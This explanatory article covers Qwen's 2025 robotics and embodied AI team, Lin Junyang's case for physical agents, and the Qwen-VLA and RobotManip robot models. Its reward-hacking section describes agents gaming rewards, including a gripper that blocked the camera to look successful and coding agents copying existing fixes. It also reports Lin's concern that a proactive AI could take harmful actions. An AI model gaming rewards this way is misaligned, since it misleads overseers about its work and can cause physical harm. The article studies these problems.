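# Lin Junyang and Qwen's robotics and embodied AI team

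## What Lin announced in October 2025 and how the press reported it

On Wednesday 8 October 2025, Lin Junyang, Qwen's technology lead, who also goes by Justin Lin, announced on X that Qwen had a new team working on robots. Qwen is the unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba that builds the AI models of the same name, known in Chinese as Tongyi Qianwen. Alibaba publishes many of the models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so outside developers can run and modify them.

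The press reported only parts of Lin's post. Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) quoted the phrase "small team for robotics and embodied AI" and reported that the team sits inside Qwen. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, gave the fullest English version of the rest. Lin wrote that multimodal foundation models were evolving into foundation agents, which use tools and memory to carry out long-horizon reasoning through reinforcement learning. He added that "they should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world." TechNode credits the Chinese site IThome, so even this quotation may have been translated into Chinese and back into English.

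A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. A multimodal one learns from several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. One example is Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba presented two weeks before the post. It takes in text, images, audio and video and replies in text and speech in real time, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud’s Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

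Given a goal, an agent picks a step, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, keeps what it needs in memory and picks the next step. "Foundation agent" is Lin's term for a foundation model that works this way over many steps. A task is long-horizon when its many steps depend on each other, so that an early mistake affects every later one. Lin named reinforcement learning as the training method. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

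Embodied AI perceives and acts in physical surroundings through a body, usually a robot. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly, for AI integrated with robots, drones, vehicles and other physical systems. A model that steers a gripper towards a cup would count, unlike a chatbot that describes a photograph of one.

According to press reports, Lin announced in the post that Qwen had a small robotics and embodied AI team because, in his opinion, agents should move into the physical world.

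### Lin's position at Qwen

Outlets disagreed about how senior Lin was. Bloomberg called him technology lead and noted that he had helped develop models that process sounds and images as well as text. TechNode called him the head of Qwen. Pandaily's *Alibaba Launches Robotics and Embodied AI* (2025) calls him head of technology in one paragraph and head of all of Tongyi Qianwen in another. Digital Watch's *Alibaba’s Qwen lab launches robotics unit to drive embodied AI* calls him a "Qwen researcher".

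The most detailed account, by 陳 (Chen Wei-ting) for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, is in Chinese. Chen describes Lin as technical lead and credits him with leading the development of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-Max, then the largest Qwen model. Chen also names Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, as head of the Tongyi lab. Lin therefore led technical work on the models but did not run the lab, so headlines that treat his post as a decision of the whole group may overstate it.

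Lin studied at Peking University and joined Alibaba in 2019, according to AI Engineer's biography, *Junyang Lin*. His early research included KOBE, a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao. By 2025 he was presenting Qwen to outside researchers. *Keynote Talk 2* (Lin, 2025) covered models for text, mathematics, coding, images and speech, and *The Future of Qwen* (Lin, 2025) named a generalist agent as the longer-term goal. He left Qwen in March 2026, five months after the robotics post.

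### What the reports leave open

The accounts by TechNode, Pandaily, Digital Watch and 陳 describe the team's size only as "small". They name no leader and give no budget or timetable. They also don't mention safety measures, such as who could halt a robot that did something dangerous. Lin may have included some of these details in his post, since the outlets quoted only part of it.

陳 was the only reporter to say directly that Lin had not made clear whether the team would work on physical robots at all. This is the most important gap to keep in mind when reading the headlines, because a robotics team inside a model laboratory could build machines, or it could train models and leave the machines to other companies.

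In March 2026 Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, relayed a press list of people who had apparently resigned from Qwen around the time Lin left. The list includes Binyuan Hui, who led Qwen's coding models, and describes Hui as "recently involved in robotics research". That links Hui to robotics work at Qwen, but it doesn't show that Hui led the robotics team or belonged to it.

### How the outlets read the post

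Bloomberg's report opened by saying that Alibaba was joining major global firms in "a race to build AI-powered physical products". The quoted parts of the post don't mention a product or a rival. The race is Bloomberg's own framing, which is reasonable for business readers but assumes an answer to the question 陳 left open. Chen's *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* reports that Alibaba launched a suite of AI models for robots in June 2026, which fits the narrower reading better.

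Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba personally intervenes* (2025) went further. The headline, stiffly translated into English, seems to mean that Alibaba was now doing the work itself, having backed an outside robot company the month before. That is fair, but there is little evidence for Wallstreetcn's description of the team as a "strategic extension from AI software to hardware applications". In TechNode's version, Lin wrote that he had set up the team himself, and a technology lead can start a small group without any change in the strategy of a company the size of Alibaba.

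In their translations, Wallstreetcn and Pandaily also made the team sound grander by giving it a formal title, the "Robotics and Embodied AI Group", and dropping the word "small". TechNode wrote that "they", meaning the models and agents, should enter the physical world. Wallstreetcn and Pandaily wrote that "applications" should, which makes a remark about the direction of research sound like a product plan. 陳 wrote that the Qwen team was working to turn multimodal models into agents, while in TechNode's version Lin describes this as a general trend.

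Digital Watch described the move as a significant step in a strategy to expand into "AI-powered hardware", and tied it to China's national push in robotics. Hannas and colleagues also describe this push, saying that China embraced embodied AI as a path towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) while many American and European companies were betting mainly on language models and their multimodal variants. Digital Watch inferred the link between that policy and this team, as none of Lin's quoted remarks mention China or government policy.

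Zhitong's financial news item *Alibaba establishes a robotics and embodied intelligence team* (2025) stays closest to the post. Zhitong took the announcement to mean that Alibaba was exploring how Qwen could become an agent able to act in the real world. Even this report wrongly describes the Qwen of the time as purely a language model, though Qwen had been handling images and speech for some time.

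### The X Square Robot investment

Nearly every report on the post also mentioned a deal from the previous month. On 8 September 2025, X Square Robot, a Shenzhen start-up, announced that it had raised nearly 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in a round led by Alibaba Cloud. Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Leads $140 Million Round for X Square in Embodied AI* (2025) called the investment the cloud unit's first move into embodied AI. That description applies only to Alibaba Cloud, since Digital Watch also lists the robot maker Unitree among Alibaba's investments.

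The $140 million figure is sound, though reports differed. Robotics and Automation News (2025) noted that CNBC had reported $100 million and the South China Morning Post 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). Qiao (2025), in *China's X Square Robot Secures USD140.3 Million in Series A+ Fundraiser*, also gives the higher figure. That amount is for the whole round, which Zhang (2025) reported was led jointly by Alibaba Cloud and CAS Investment. At least six investors took part, including the delivery company Meituan, and the reports don't include Alibaba Cloud's own share.

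On the day of the announcement, X Square released Wall-OSS, an open-source foundation model for robots. It also made a wheeled, two-armed humanoid called the Quanta X2. Its chief executive, Wang Qian, told Qiao that the products were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The company already had some revenue from schools, hotels and nursing homes, according to Wallstreetcn. Its chief operating officer, Yang Qian, expected "robotic butlers" within five years but admitted that AI for robots lagged behind chatbots and code generation.

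The deal reveals only a little about Lin's team. A person close to Alibaba Cloud told Qiao that the unit liked how quickly X Square improved its models, and pointed to foreign robot makers that had allied with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. This is a cloud company's reason for investing, since robot developers need a great deal of the computing that cloud companies sell. The reports present the deal and the team as parts of one push, but they cite no joint project between X Square and Qwen. Zhitong came closest, suggesting that Alibaba and X Square might first work together in manufacturing, warehousing and home robots.

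### Wu's forecast

The same reports cited a forecast that global AI investment would reach $4 trillion, which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), made on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara (Yunqi) conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has an English transcript. Wu put global AI investment over the past year at more than $400 billion and projected a cumulative total above $4 trillion over the next five years. That averages $800 billion a year, twice the past year's figure. Pandaily wrote that investment would "surge to $4 trillion within five years", which readers could easily mistake for a yearly figure, implying a tenfold rise.

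Several outlets also reported Wu as stressing that Alibaba must keep pace, but the transcript contains no such sentence. He said that demand had exceeded expectations and that Alibaba would add to its three-year, 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) plan for AI infrastructure. Digital Watch mistakenly reported 380 billion yuan as the new, higher total, although Alibaba Group described that sum as already public.

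None of this money has a stated connection to Lin's team. The forecast covers all kinds of AI, and the plan pays for cloud and AI infrastructure. KrASIA's *Alibaba forms in-house robotics team* says only that the team "aligns with" Wu's outlook.

Other parts of the speech are much closer to Lin's post, but the robotics reports left them out. In Geopolitechs' transcript, Wu describes a present stage in which AI uses tools to act in both the digital and the physical world, including by operating physical devices. He argues that to surpass people, AI will have to learn from raw data about the physical world instead of from human summaries of it. He also imagines agents and robots one day outnumbering humans. Lin's line about leaving the virtual world was consistent with what his chief executive had said at a conference two weeks earlier.

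### SoftBank and Nvidia

The day's bigger robotics story was the agreement by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to buy ABB's robotics business. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025) confirms the date, 8 October, and gives the price as $5.375 billion, which the press rounded to $5.4 billion. The deal still needed approval from regulators in the European Union, China and the United States, and SoftBank expected to close it in mid-to-late 2026, though some reports wrote as if the purchase were complete. The business had more than 7,000 employees and supplied robots to manufacturers such as BMW, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Buy ABB's Robotics Arm in $5.4 Billion Deal* (2025). Because Lin's announcement and the SoftBank deal fell on the same day, it was easy to write about them as part of a global race, though they differ enormously in scale.

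Press coverage of Lin's announcement cited remarks that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, had made to shareholders more than three months earlier, on 25 June 2025. Huang called AI and robotics a multitrillion-dollar opportunity, according to TVBS News' *NVIDIA shifts from chip maker to AI infrastructure provider* (2025). He looked forward to billions of robots running on Nvidia technology and to "hundreds of thousands of robotic factories", as Quartz quoted him. Pandaily put the number of factories at only tens of thousands.

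Wallstreetcn, Pandaily and KrASIA all cited Nvidia as part of the wider robotics push that Alibaba was joining, but they did not mention that the two companies had become partners in robotics at the September conference. Geopolitechs reported that, under the agreement, Alibaba Cloud's platform for AI developers would include Nvidia's software for simulating robots, generating artificial training data and training robots by reinforcement learning. At the same event, two weeks before Lin's post, Alibaba Group promoted Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, as "optimal for robotics and navigation".

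## Lin's argument for moving from multimodal models to physical action

In his October post Lin stated a conclusion and only sketched his reasons. He explained himself more fully on three other occasions. In June 2025, four months before the post, he spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference. On 10 January 2026 he gave a talk called "Towards a Generalist Agent" and joined a panel at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. On 26 March 2026, after leaving Alibaba, he published an essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He discussed robots only in January, so the full argument has to be pieced together:

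1. Multimodal models are becoming agents that use tools and memory. (Lin's own claim, in the post.)
2. Reinforcement learning teaches these agents to reason over long tasks. (Also his own claim, in the post.)
3. Agents improve through feedback from an environment, and computers offer only fairly simple environments. (Lin made the first point in June 2025 and the second in January 2026. Joining them is a reconstruction.)
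4. Controlling a robot resembles writing code or operating a screen, because in each case the model turns language into action. (A reconstruction of a brief remark from January 2026.)

This leads to the conclusion Lin stated in the post, that agents should enter the physical world. The parts the press quoted don't show whether he already had the points about simple environments and coding in mind in October.

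### From models to agents

In June 2025 Lin told developers that Qwen was moving "from the era of training models to training agents". He showed Qwen3 calling a tool in the middle of its reasoning, reading the result and carrying on. In one demonstration it tidied a computer's desktop this way, though he called these examples very simple. He wanted models to take in much longer inputs, partly for memory, and said an agent could hardly operate a computer through its screen without vision.

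By January Lin had changed the title of his standard talk from "Towards a Generalist Model" to "Towards a Generalist Agent". He said "agent" seemed the larger idea because people pick up tools on their own, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

Other speakers at the summit gave evidence of this shift, though all their examples involved work on computers. The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, said that agents could already work in the background for three to five hours and complete one to two days of human work. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a task, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

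### What reinforcement learning has taught them

In the June talk, Lin's main evidence for reinforcement learning came from mathematics. As Qwen trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from about 65 to 80. A mathematics problem doesn't change while the model works on it, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can act, notice that the action failed and try something else.

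Lin drew this distinction himself in the March essay, writing that a reasoning model has to reach a correct answer, while an agent has to keep making progress as it deals with its surroundings. An agent must decide when to stop thinking and act, cope with incomplete observations and revise its plan after failures. He also wrote that a longer chain of reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more intelligent. In June he had put more weight on length, showing how Qwen3's AIME score climbed from just over 40 to more than 80 as it thought for longer.

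The January speakers disagreed about how much more reinforcement learning could deliver. Lin said on the panel that developers were still at an early stage and had left much of its potential unused. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said further training still helped, but not that much.

For robots, a lot depends on how developers score an attempt. Lin argued in his talk that developers used to need labelled examples of inputs and correct outputs, but can now apply the new method to almost anything once they have solved the reasoning and the evaluation. He called this a small reason why someone who had worked on language models dared to work on robots and on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and an instruction and output a robot's movements.

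But evaluation is the hard part. A computer can run a program and check the result, but judging whether a robot has tidied a room properly takes a person or a very good automatic judge. Tang warned at the same event that developers were running out of tasks a computer can check, and that entering the physical world would make feedback harder to design. Lin admitted on the panel that nobody really knew how to measure the success of an AI involved in every part of life, whereas recommendation systems had clicks and purchases.

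### Why computers might not be enough

Lin made his clearest case for physical feedback during the January panel. He said today's agents work in "mostly computer-based environments". He gave the example of drug research, where researchers still have to run physical experiments to learn whether a drug works, even after the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Lin imagined AI directing robots to run those experiments. This was the kind of long task he had in mind for agents, "not just writing files on a computer".

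Lin expected some progress within the year and said the following three to five years would be more interesting, probably with the help of embodied AI. He did not go as far as predicting that general-purpose robots would be ready by 2031.

The drug example supports the claim that AI needs results from the physical world. It gives less support to the claim that AI needs a body, because laboratories already hire people to run experiments and an AI system could learn from their results. Lin complained that this is slow. Robots would therefore have to be faster or cheaper than the technicians they replaced, and his argument doesn't establish whether they would be.

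Other Chinese model companies have reasoned similarly. DeepSeek and MiniMax were recruiting for embodied AI by December 2026, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), and DeepSeek told applicants that giving models the ability to understand and change the physical world was a key step towards artificial general intelligence.

### Is controlling a robot like coding?

In his January talk, Lin described an internal discussion at Qwen about VLA models and coding models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that with either one "you're still converting language into an embodied model". The phrase is just as odd in Wallstreetcn's version, but he most likely meant that both kinds of model turn instructions in words into action. He found this encouraging because it suggested that a team experienced in language and code could make progress on robots.

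The comparison is literally true of one approach to robotics. Ma Xiaojian, who heads a joint laboratory of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told People's Daily Online in June 2026 that some developers have a language model write the robot's control program, which links perception, planning and movement.

VLA models fit less well. A coding agent chooses from a fixed set of symbols, and a small mistake usually produces an error message, whereas a robot arm has to keep adjusting its position, speed and force. *Qwen-VLA*, Alibaba Cloud's introduction to a later robot model, describes the task as "continuous action generation" and calls understanding the world only the first step. Some roboticists doubt that language is the right foundation. Chen Jianyu, founder of the humanoid-robot company Robot Era, prefers world models, which learn from video to predict physical interactions,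 according to *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up* (闫, 2026).

Two of Lin's own examples make the comparison easier to test. He said that when a coding agent opens a folder to see what is inside, it is already interacting with an environment. He also asked whether an agent in the physical world could pour tea, and said that Qwen really wanted to do this. He didn't compare the two step by step, but it is easy to fill in the steps:

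| Stage | Coding agent looking for a bug | Robot pouring tea |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads the exact names of folders and files | Estimates from camera images where the pot and cup are |
| Plan | Picks the folder most likely to contain the bug | Decides to grip the pot, move the spout over the cup, tilt and stop |
| Action | Sends a command to open the folder | Moves its arm while adjusting its grip and the angle of the pot |
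| Feedback | Receives a list of files or an error message | Watches the tea rise, possibly with its own hand in the way |
| Recovery | Goes back and opens another folder | Can stop pouring, but can't put spilt tea back or mend a broken cup |

Both agents go through the same loop, so Lin's comparison holds at that level. The agents differ in how much they know about their surroundings and how easily they can undo a mistake.

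Lin openly conceded that perception was a weakness. He said in January that AI models could make out very fine details, sometimes better than people, yet couldn't reliably tell left from right or front from back. His team had spent a long time testing models on which way a living subject was facing. Confusing left and right could lead a chatbot to describe a photograph incorrectly, or a robot to pour hot tea beside the cup. Lin treated this as a problem to solve and one of his reasons for wanting to build a VLA model.

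### How errors compound

On the January panel, Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, pointed out that performance falls exponentially when developers chain agents that each make some mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a failure, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

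If pouring tea takes ten steps, a robot that is 95% reliable at each step completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% reliability per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but only about 37% of the time if the task takes a hundred steps.

Recovering from failed steps raises these figures a great deal. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the ten-step task about 98% of the time. If it can retry only half of its failures, because the other half end in a spill or a breakage, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time.

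This helps to explain how a digital agent can complete hundreds of tool calls. If it couldn't recover from errors, it would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step to have an even chance of completing 250 of them. A coding agent can often read the error message and try again. A robot has fewer chances to retry, so it needs either more reliable steps or tasks in which mistakes do little harm.

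### Slow trials and expensive mistakes

In the March essay, Lin wrote that reinforcement learning for language models needs feedback that is "deterministic, stable, and scalable". It also needs a very large number of attempts, known as rollouts. He wrote that collecting them becomes difficult even when training coding agents, because expensive chips stand idle while an agent waits for a program to run and the training system waits for finished attempts.

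Waiting is a bigger problem with robots. If one attempt at pouring tea takes a minute, including the time to empty the cup and put everything back, a single robot working without a break would need 69 days to make 100,000 attempts. A hundred robots could do it in about 17 hours, but someone would have to buy and repair them. The feedback would also be less stable, because the cup never ends up in quite the same place and the gripper wears down.

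Robot makers describe the same problem. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, reported by 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president of AgiBot, said that physical trials are costly and slow to give feedback, and that one failure can destroy parts or even the whole robot. AgiBot has nevertheless used about a hundred robots at once for reinforcement learning, so the obstacle is largely expense.

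In his January remarks, Lin wanted environments as complex as the human world, and in his March essay he wanted feedback that developers could repeat reliably at scale. These goals are in tension, but he doesn't contradict himself, because the essay also lists realism and variety among the qualities of a good training environment. He doesn't explain, however, how to get all of these qualities at once in a real kitchen.

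The usual reply is that a robot can do most of its learning elsewhere, and Ma described two ways to do this. Developers can train a model on recorded data, including internet video, first-person video and data from other robots, and then refine it with examples in which a person controls the robot remotely. They can also build a detailed simulation of a real place, often called a digital twin, let the robot fail there as often as necessary, and then transfer what it has learned to a physical machine.

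Both methods reduce the need for physical trials, but neither eliminates it. A video of someone pouring tea doesn't record how hard they gripped the pot, or what would have happened if they had tilted it further. Lin said in January that most online video shows people from the outside, while a robot needs something closer to the first-person view that smart glasses could record. Ma said that the first method depends heavily on good data, consistent robot bodies and a great deal of real interaction, which developers can't yet collect cheaply. A simulation's usefulness depends on how accurately it models friction, liquids and soft objects, and a robot may learn habits that work only because of errors in that model.

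Yao estimated that robot developers have less than a ten-thousandth as much training data as leading language models use. He thought a robot might need about 100 million hours of data to follow open-ended instructions out of the box, and that even then it would succeed at common tasks only 70% to 80% of the time. At a 75% success rate, a robot would complete three such tasks in a row about 42% of the time.

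Several speakers at Yao's forum expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to five years, close to Lin's own timeline. But a month later, experts at a Beijing robot conference said embodied AI was at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026).

Robots already do useful work where the surroundings are predictable. Chi (2026), in *China’s embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*, describes a plant in Nanchang where eight AgiBot robots test tablet computers. Project managers reported that the robots reached 80% to 90% of human efficiency and had run continuously for more than 3,000 hours. This is progress in physical action, but the robots repeat the same tests on the same kind of product. Lin wanted a generalist agent, which would have to handle cups and work in kitchens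 it had never seen.

### Reward hacking

Lin also warned in his essay about reward hacking, which bears directly on his case for robots. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Lin called it the hardest challenge in training agents and wrote that it becomes "much more dangerous" once a model has meaningful access to tools.

A tool that helps an agent do its task can also help it reach the reward by a shortcut. A model with a search engine may look up the answer to a question instead of working it out. A coding agent asked to fix an old bug may find the later fix elsewhere in the project's files and copy it. Training then reinforces the shortcut, and the model's scores may look superhuman even though it has mostly learned to cheat.

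In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. Those choices trained a reward predictor, which in turn trained the agent (DeepMind, 2017). The method worked on Atari games and simulated robot movement, and people had to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

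OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rewarded this because it looked like success. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

The gripper case shows how easily reward hacking arises when people judge physical actions through a camera. It doesn't test Lin's claim that tools make the problem worse, because the gripper had no search engine or other extra tools. A tea-pouring robot could similarly earn its reward by holding the pot so that it hid an empty cup. The mistake would be harmless in a simulation, but a real robot might be pouring hot water onto the table.

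Lin expected the next serious research bottlenecks to include designing environments, building evaluators that are hard to fool and preventing cheating. He didn't offer solutions to these problems, but he still thought the move towards agents was right, because a model that can use tools is more useful than one that can only think.

### AI that acts on its own initiative

Lin raised a separate safety concern during the January panel. ChinaTalk's shortened translation omits it, but Wallstreetcn's longer transcript and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) include it. When Li asked about the next major change in AI, Lin suggested that systems, which a person currently has to start off, might become more proactive. In future, he said, an AI might respond to its environment and decide for itself what to do.

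He then said he was very concerned about safety. He worried less about AI saying the wrong thing than about it "doing things it shouldn't", in Wallstreetcn's translation. His example was an AI deciding to throw a bomb into a conference hall. Geopolitechs translates his term as "behavioral safety". Lin compared the task to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

He was talking about AI in general, but the concern applies especially to robots. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas a robot can carry out a bad decision itself. Lin still called this kind of active learning a very important research direction. He didn't say how developers should instil the right values, or how to stop a system that had already started doing harm.

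## The robot models Qwen released and Lin's new company

Lin left Qwen in early March 2026, before it published the robot model Qwen-VLA in May and three more in June. The list of resignations that Willison relayed suggests that several colleagues left at about the same time, but it doesn't explain why Lin left.

Lin is still credited on at least some of this work. Alibaba Cloud lists him as a core contributor to Qwen-VLA, and he has the same credit in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026). The credit doesn't show how much he did. Zhou Jingren, who headed the whole lab, is also a core contributor on the Qwen-VLA and Qwen-RobotManip papers, while Binyuan Hui, whom the press list linked to robotics, appears on neither. Different people led those two projects, though many names overlap. Neither paper mentions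 the team that Lin announced in October, so that team may have built all, some or none of the models.

In October, 陳 raised the question of whether Qwen would work with physical robots at all, and the papers show that it did. Alibaba Cloud's researchers recorded more than 1,000 hours of movements on real robots for Qwen-VLA and tested it on ALOHA, a platform with two arms and three cameras. But they were training models for existing robots, not designing new ones. In the RobotManip paper, Yuan and colleagues thank the robot maker AgileX for hardware support and a national pilot base for providing robots and a place to test them.

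### How Qwen-VLA turns an instruction into movement

Qwen-VLA combines two models. The larger one, the backbone, is Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with about 4 billion parameters. It interprets the robot's camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup". The smaller one, the decoder, has about 1.15 billion parameters and turns the backbone's output into movement commands for the robot.

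The same numbers can stand for joint angles on one robot and the distance the gripper should travel on another, so each instruction begins with a short description of the robot: its name, whether it has one arm or two, how many commands it takes per second and how many the model should predict. To use the model on another robot, the researchers change this description but not the architecture.

The decoder uses flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement. In training, the researchers take a recorded movement *a* and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*, and blend them:

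*x* = (1 − *τ*)*a* + *τε*

Here *τ* runs from 0 (only the movement) to 1 (only noise). The decoder receives the blend and the backbone's output, and learns to predict the direction from the movement to the noise, *ε* − *a*. To produce a new movement, it starts with pure noise and takes a few steps in the opposite direction.

Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.4 and the noise is 1.0. The direction is 0.6, so two half-steps back take the value from 1.0 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The real decoder does this for a block of 16 commands at once. If the robot takes 30 commands a second, the block lasts about half a second. The model then processes a new observation and generates the next block. The decoder can output any value in a range, which suits an arm that has to make fine adjustments.

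### Training Qwen-VLA

In the first stage of training, the researchers freeze the backbone and teach the decoder to produce movements from text alone. They think of an instruction as a compressed description of a movement, which the decoder should learn to unpack before it also has to process camera images. In one comparison, adding this stage raised the success rate on Simpler-WidowX, a simulated test with a one-armed robot, from 60.9% to 71.1%.

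The researchers next train both parts together in joint pretraining. Examples of robots handling objects make up 74.2% of the data. The rest includes navigation, simulated movements, first-person recordings of human hands, and ordinary image-and-text tasks that help the backbone keep its existing knowledge. The researchers then fine-tune the model on selected demonstrations.

The final stage is reinforcement learning, which Lin had emphasised in his October post. The model trained in 128 simulated environments at once and received a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The simulator checked whether the task was complete, without a human judge.

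The reinforcement learning stage added little. Success on Simpler-WidowX, where the model had practised, rose from 70.8% to 73.7%, and every other result changed by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped far more, raising success on RoboTwin-Easy, a simulated two-arm test, from 64.3% to 86.3%. The version for the real ALOHA robot skipped reinforcement learning. Qwen-VLA therefore learned to act mainly by imitation, which gives only weak support to Lin's emphasis on reinforcement learning. The researchers deliberately kept this stage narrow, using one simulator, so more varied practice might achieve more.

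### What the tests of Qwen-VLA found

The table gives success rates on each test for Qwen-VLA and the strongest rival that Alibaba Cloud compared it with. In the first four rows, each rival's result comes from a version tuned for that test, while Qwen-VLA's results all come from a single version.

| Test | What the robot has to do | Qwen-VLA | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulated tabletop tasks with one arm | 97.9% | 98.6% (ABot-M0) |
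| RoboCasa-GR1 | Simulated kitchen tasks with a humanoid | 56.7% | 58.3% (ABot-M0) |
| Simpler-WidowX | Simulated tabletop tasks modelled on a real robot | 73.7% | 64.6% (StarVLA-OFT) |
| RoboTwin-Hard | Simulated two-armed tasks in varied scenes | 87.2% | 85.0% (ABot-M0) |
| ALOHA, familiar | Real tasks like those in its demonstrations | 83.6% | 71.6% (π0.5) |
| ALOHA, changed | Real tasks with new colours, objects, positions, backgrounds or wording | 76.9% | 41.5% (π0.5) |
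| SimplerEnv-OOD | Simulated tasks of a kind missing from fine-tuning | 32.0% | 12.6% (π0.5) |
| DOMINO | Simulated tasks with moving objects | 26.6% | 24.1% (LingBot-VA) |

The ALOHA tests are the most informative, because they used a physical robot and included a control, an identical model trained on the ALOHA demonstrations without the earlier pretraining. The control succeeded only 36.2% of the time when conditions changed, so most of the full model's advantage came from pretraining. Even the full model succeeded only 53.8% of the time when the objects were in new positions. It also folded towels less reliably than π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence (65.4% against 80.8%). The samples were also small, since the percentages for each kind of changed condition are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 attempts at each.

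Lin said in January that AI models couldn't reliably tell left from right or front from back. The SimplerEnv-OOD tests show how this affects a robot. In these tests, Qwen-VLA moved a spoon to the right of a cloth in 33.3% of attempts and put a carrot in front of a plate in only 4.2%. Alibaba Cloud's researchers acknowledge that most of their tests are short and that long, failure-prone real-world work remains an open challenge.

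### RobotManip and its training data

On 16 June 2026 Qwen released the Qwen-Robot Suite, a set of three models. RobotManip handles objects, RobotNav steers a moving robot, and RobotWorld predicts what a camera will see.

RobotManip has the same backbone as Qwen-VLA and also uses flow matching, but represents movement differently. Qwen-VLA puts each robot's values in the first available places of a list, so the third number might be an angle for one robot and a distance for another. RobotManip's list has 80 places, 58 of which have a fixed meaning. Each arm gets 29: seven for its joints, nine for the position and orientation of its gripper or hand, one for the gripper's opening and 12 for finger joints. The remaining 22 are reserved for other parts, such as a moving base. If a robot has only one arm, the other arm's places stay empty and training ignores them.

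The same motion can also have different coordinates on different robots. If two arms face each other across a table, moving a cup towards the window may be a move left for one and right for the other. RobotManip describes the gripper's movement relative to a camera, so movements that look alike in the image have similar numbers. This requires knowing the camera's exact position and angle.

Yuan and colleagues tested both ideas by fine-tuning the model on about 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot and 130 from another, made by ARX. They then tried the ARX robot on four tasks it had no demonstrations for. It succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 12.5% without the camera-relative movements and 7.5% without the shared layout.

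The team trained RobotManip on about 38,100 hours of manipulation data, all from public sources, but about 24,800 of those hours are synthetic. To make them, the researchers took 1,933 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, erased the people's arms and drew robot arms in their place, repeating this for 15 types of robot. They used the point midway between the thumb and fingertips as the gripper's position, and the distance between them as its opening. About 11,400 more hours came from robot datasets, but more than 3,600 of those were simulated.

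Adding the synthetic data to the robot data raised the success rate from 54.7% to 58.7% in a RoboTwin test that varied the background, lighting, clutter and table height together. Adding the original human videos instead raised it to 55.0%. The full 38,100 hours are still less than 1/2,000 of the 100 million hours that Yao of AgiBot thought a robot might need.

Yuan and colleagues also cast doubt on some of the tests used for Qwen-VLA a month earlier. A version of RobotManip with no robot pretraining scored 98.2% on LIBERO, slightly better than Qwen-VLA. But on RoboTwin, its success rate fell from 71.6% in the standard scene to 22.6% when everything varied at once, while the pretrained version's fell only from 73.2% to 62.6%. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a robot could handle unfamiliar conditions.

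### RobotManip on RoboChallenge

RoboChallenge's Table30 test is more demanding, with 30 tasks on real robots across four platforms. In June 2026, RobotManip ranked first in the generalist track, succeeding in 45% of attempts. The next model, DM0, succeeded in 37%, and π0.5 in about 18%.

RobotManip's process score was 59.83, against 48.43 for DM0. This score gives credit for partial progress. For example, RobotManip never fully succeeded in wiping a table, but it scored 72.5 on that task.

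A "generalist" model in RoboChallenge only has to handle all the tasks for one robot platform. Entrants train a separate model for each platform and can use demonstrations of its tasks, so RoboChallenge measures how well a model learns a varied set of jobs. It doesn't test whether the model can do a job it has never seen.

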